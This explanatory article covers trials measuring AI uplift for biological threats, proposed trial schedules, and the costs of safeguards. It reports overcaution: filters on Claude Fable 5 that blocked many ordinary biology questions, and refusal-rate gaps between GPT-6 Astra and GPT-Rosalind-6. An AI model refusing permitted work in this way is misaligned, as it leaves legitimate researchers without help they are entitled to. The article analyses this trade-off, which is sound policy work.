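Experts' existing ability would not inflate measured uplift in a randomised trial, because the control group would contain equally able experts. Gupta and colleagues' claim that it would is therefore not a good reason to exclude experts. Their better argument is that many safety policies set a threshold based on whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. This justifies testing non-experts for that threshold, but the danger from experts needs a separate test.

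Almost all the evidence on experts comes from written tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 study found a small, statistically insignificant gain. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift from Claude 3. In Anthropic's later trials, PhD biologists wrote substantially better plans with newer models, though the plans still contained serious errors. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of uplift among experts.

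Such a trial would be hard to run because the difference between two experts, such as a postdoctoral researcher with three years of experience and a professor with 20, may be larger than the effect of AI on either of them. One solution is to test each expert with and without AI. A finding that AI saved postdocs 40% of their time on a harmless procedure would show that help with single steps benefits people who can already do the rest, but not that they could make a weapon.

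### Trials and release schedules

Luca Righetti, who helped run the eight-week laboratory trial, drew five lessons from it in a February 2026 post for METR. The first is that such trials don't fit commercial schedules. Four new frontier models launched during the trial, so its result applies to tools that companies were already replacing.

Righetti proposes running trials about every six months, because he doesn't think developers can run one for every release. Developers would use the trials to check the benchmarks, which they can run on each new model. If uplift in the trials rises along with benchmark scores, a developer can put more trust in benchmarks between trials. If scores rise and uplift doesn't, the benchmarks are measuring something that novices can't use.

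The plan is affordable, since the eight-week trial cost $1.9 million. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million, but models overtake experts on most benchmarks within months, so most benchmarks can rule out risk only for a short time. Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff a greater constraint than money. He hopes dedicated teams will make trials faster, and suggests that companies could share the costs or that government safety institutes could run the trials.

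Two trials a year would still produce imprecise answers at first. Five trials of the same size would together have about 380 people per group, roughly enough to detect a near doubling in the completion rate. That would take two and a half years, and the pooled result would average over several generations of models. Righetti points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving participants another model is easy. Giving the same participants several models works if researchers want to know how much current models help as a group. To find out whether one model helps more than another, they would need to assign people to different models, and each comparison would include fewer people.

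His proposal also depends on being able to reverse a release. If a later trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards. A company can't do this for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so even a trial that started immediately would finish too late.

Righetti thinks the 2025 result should lower estimates of the risk from the models of that time, but he doesn't know whether trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects. He gives more attention to the possibility that trials understate them, because participants may be slow to learn to use models and other companies may take months to build useful tools around the models. He therefore wants policymakers to weigh trials alongside other evidence. He also warns that this trial tested only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work,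 and that trials of teams of experts working on novel weapons would be much harder to design.

### The cost of being wrong

A developer that overestimates uplift may block useful science. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions. An update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%, and in September Anthropic began to give vetted life scientists more access. Researchers therefore had a less useful tool for weeks or months. The reduction in false blocks is an improvement only if the filter still stops dangerous requests, which the developer has to measure separately.

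OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. On the biological risk test, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and answered 63.3% correctly, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly. The difference is a rough measure of what Astra's users lose to its restrictions on this subject. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations it approves, which protects against misuse but may exclude legitimate researchers who don't belong to a suitable institution.

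In SecureBio's test, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of safe biology prompts correctly and refused 66% of high-risk ones. The best models refused more than 90% of those. OpenAI's content filters were off during the test, which may explain part of the gap.

Even a low rate of false refusals can affect many people. Suppose a model fails to answer 1% of safe biology questions properly and refuses 66% of dangerous ones. If users send a million safe questions and 100 dangerous ones, the model would fail to answer 10,000 safe questions properly and would answer 34 dangerous ones. That may be acceptable if a refusal delays a scientist by a few minutes and an answer could contribute to an epidemic. The refusals would do more harm than good if the scientists gave up on developing a treatment while the attackers found the same answer elsewhere.

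The opposite error is to add safeguards too late. Righetti estimates that recent filters for chemical and biological questions took teams of engineers months to build. If a company starts this work only after a trial shows dangerous uplift, it must delay its next model or leave users with an unprotected one. He recommends building and testing safeguards early, and deciding in advance which results would make them compulsory. Early use also lets a company find and fix false refusals before the safeguards become essential. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* similarly described the company's safeguards before it had classified any model as High. The document said that the need for laboratories and materials was still a barrier, but not an absolute one.

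A simple calculation shows why a small chance of dangerous uplift can be enough to justify safeguards. If p is the probability that a model gives dangerous uplift, safeguards have the lower expected cost when

p > cost of needless safeguards / (cost of needless safeguards + cost of missing safeguards)

If omitting needed safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as adding needless ones, safeguards are worthwhile once the probability that they are needed exceeds about 2%. A trial that finds no significant uplift but can't rule out a doubling may leave that probability well above 2%. If the two harms were equal, the probability would have to exceed 50%, and the same trial might justify releasing the model without safeguards.

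Nobody knows precisely how much safeguards hinder legitimate research, and the effect depends on the safeguard. Refusing all questions about viruses would slow medical research much more than logging unusual requests would. Some measures don't require an estimate of any particular model's uplift. AI companies and scientists have urged the US government to require makers of synthetic DNA to screen every order and check that the customer is legitimate. Screening would help whether an attacker used a chatbot, a search engine or a textbook.
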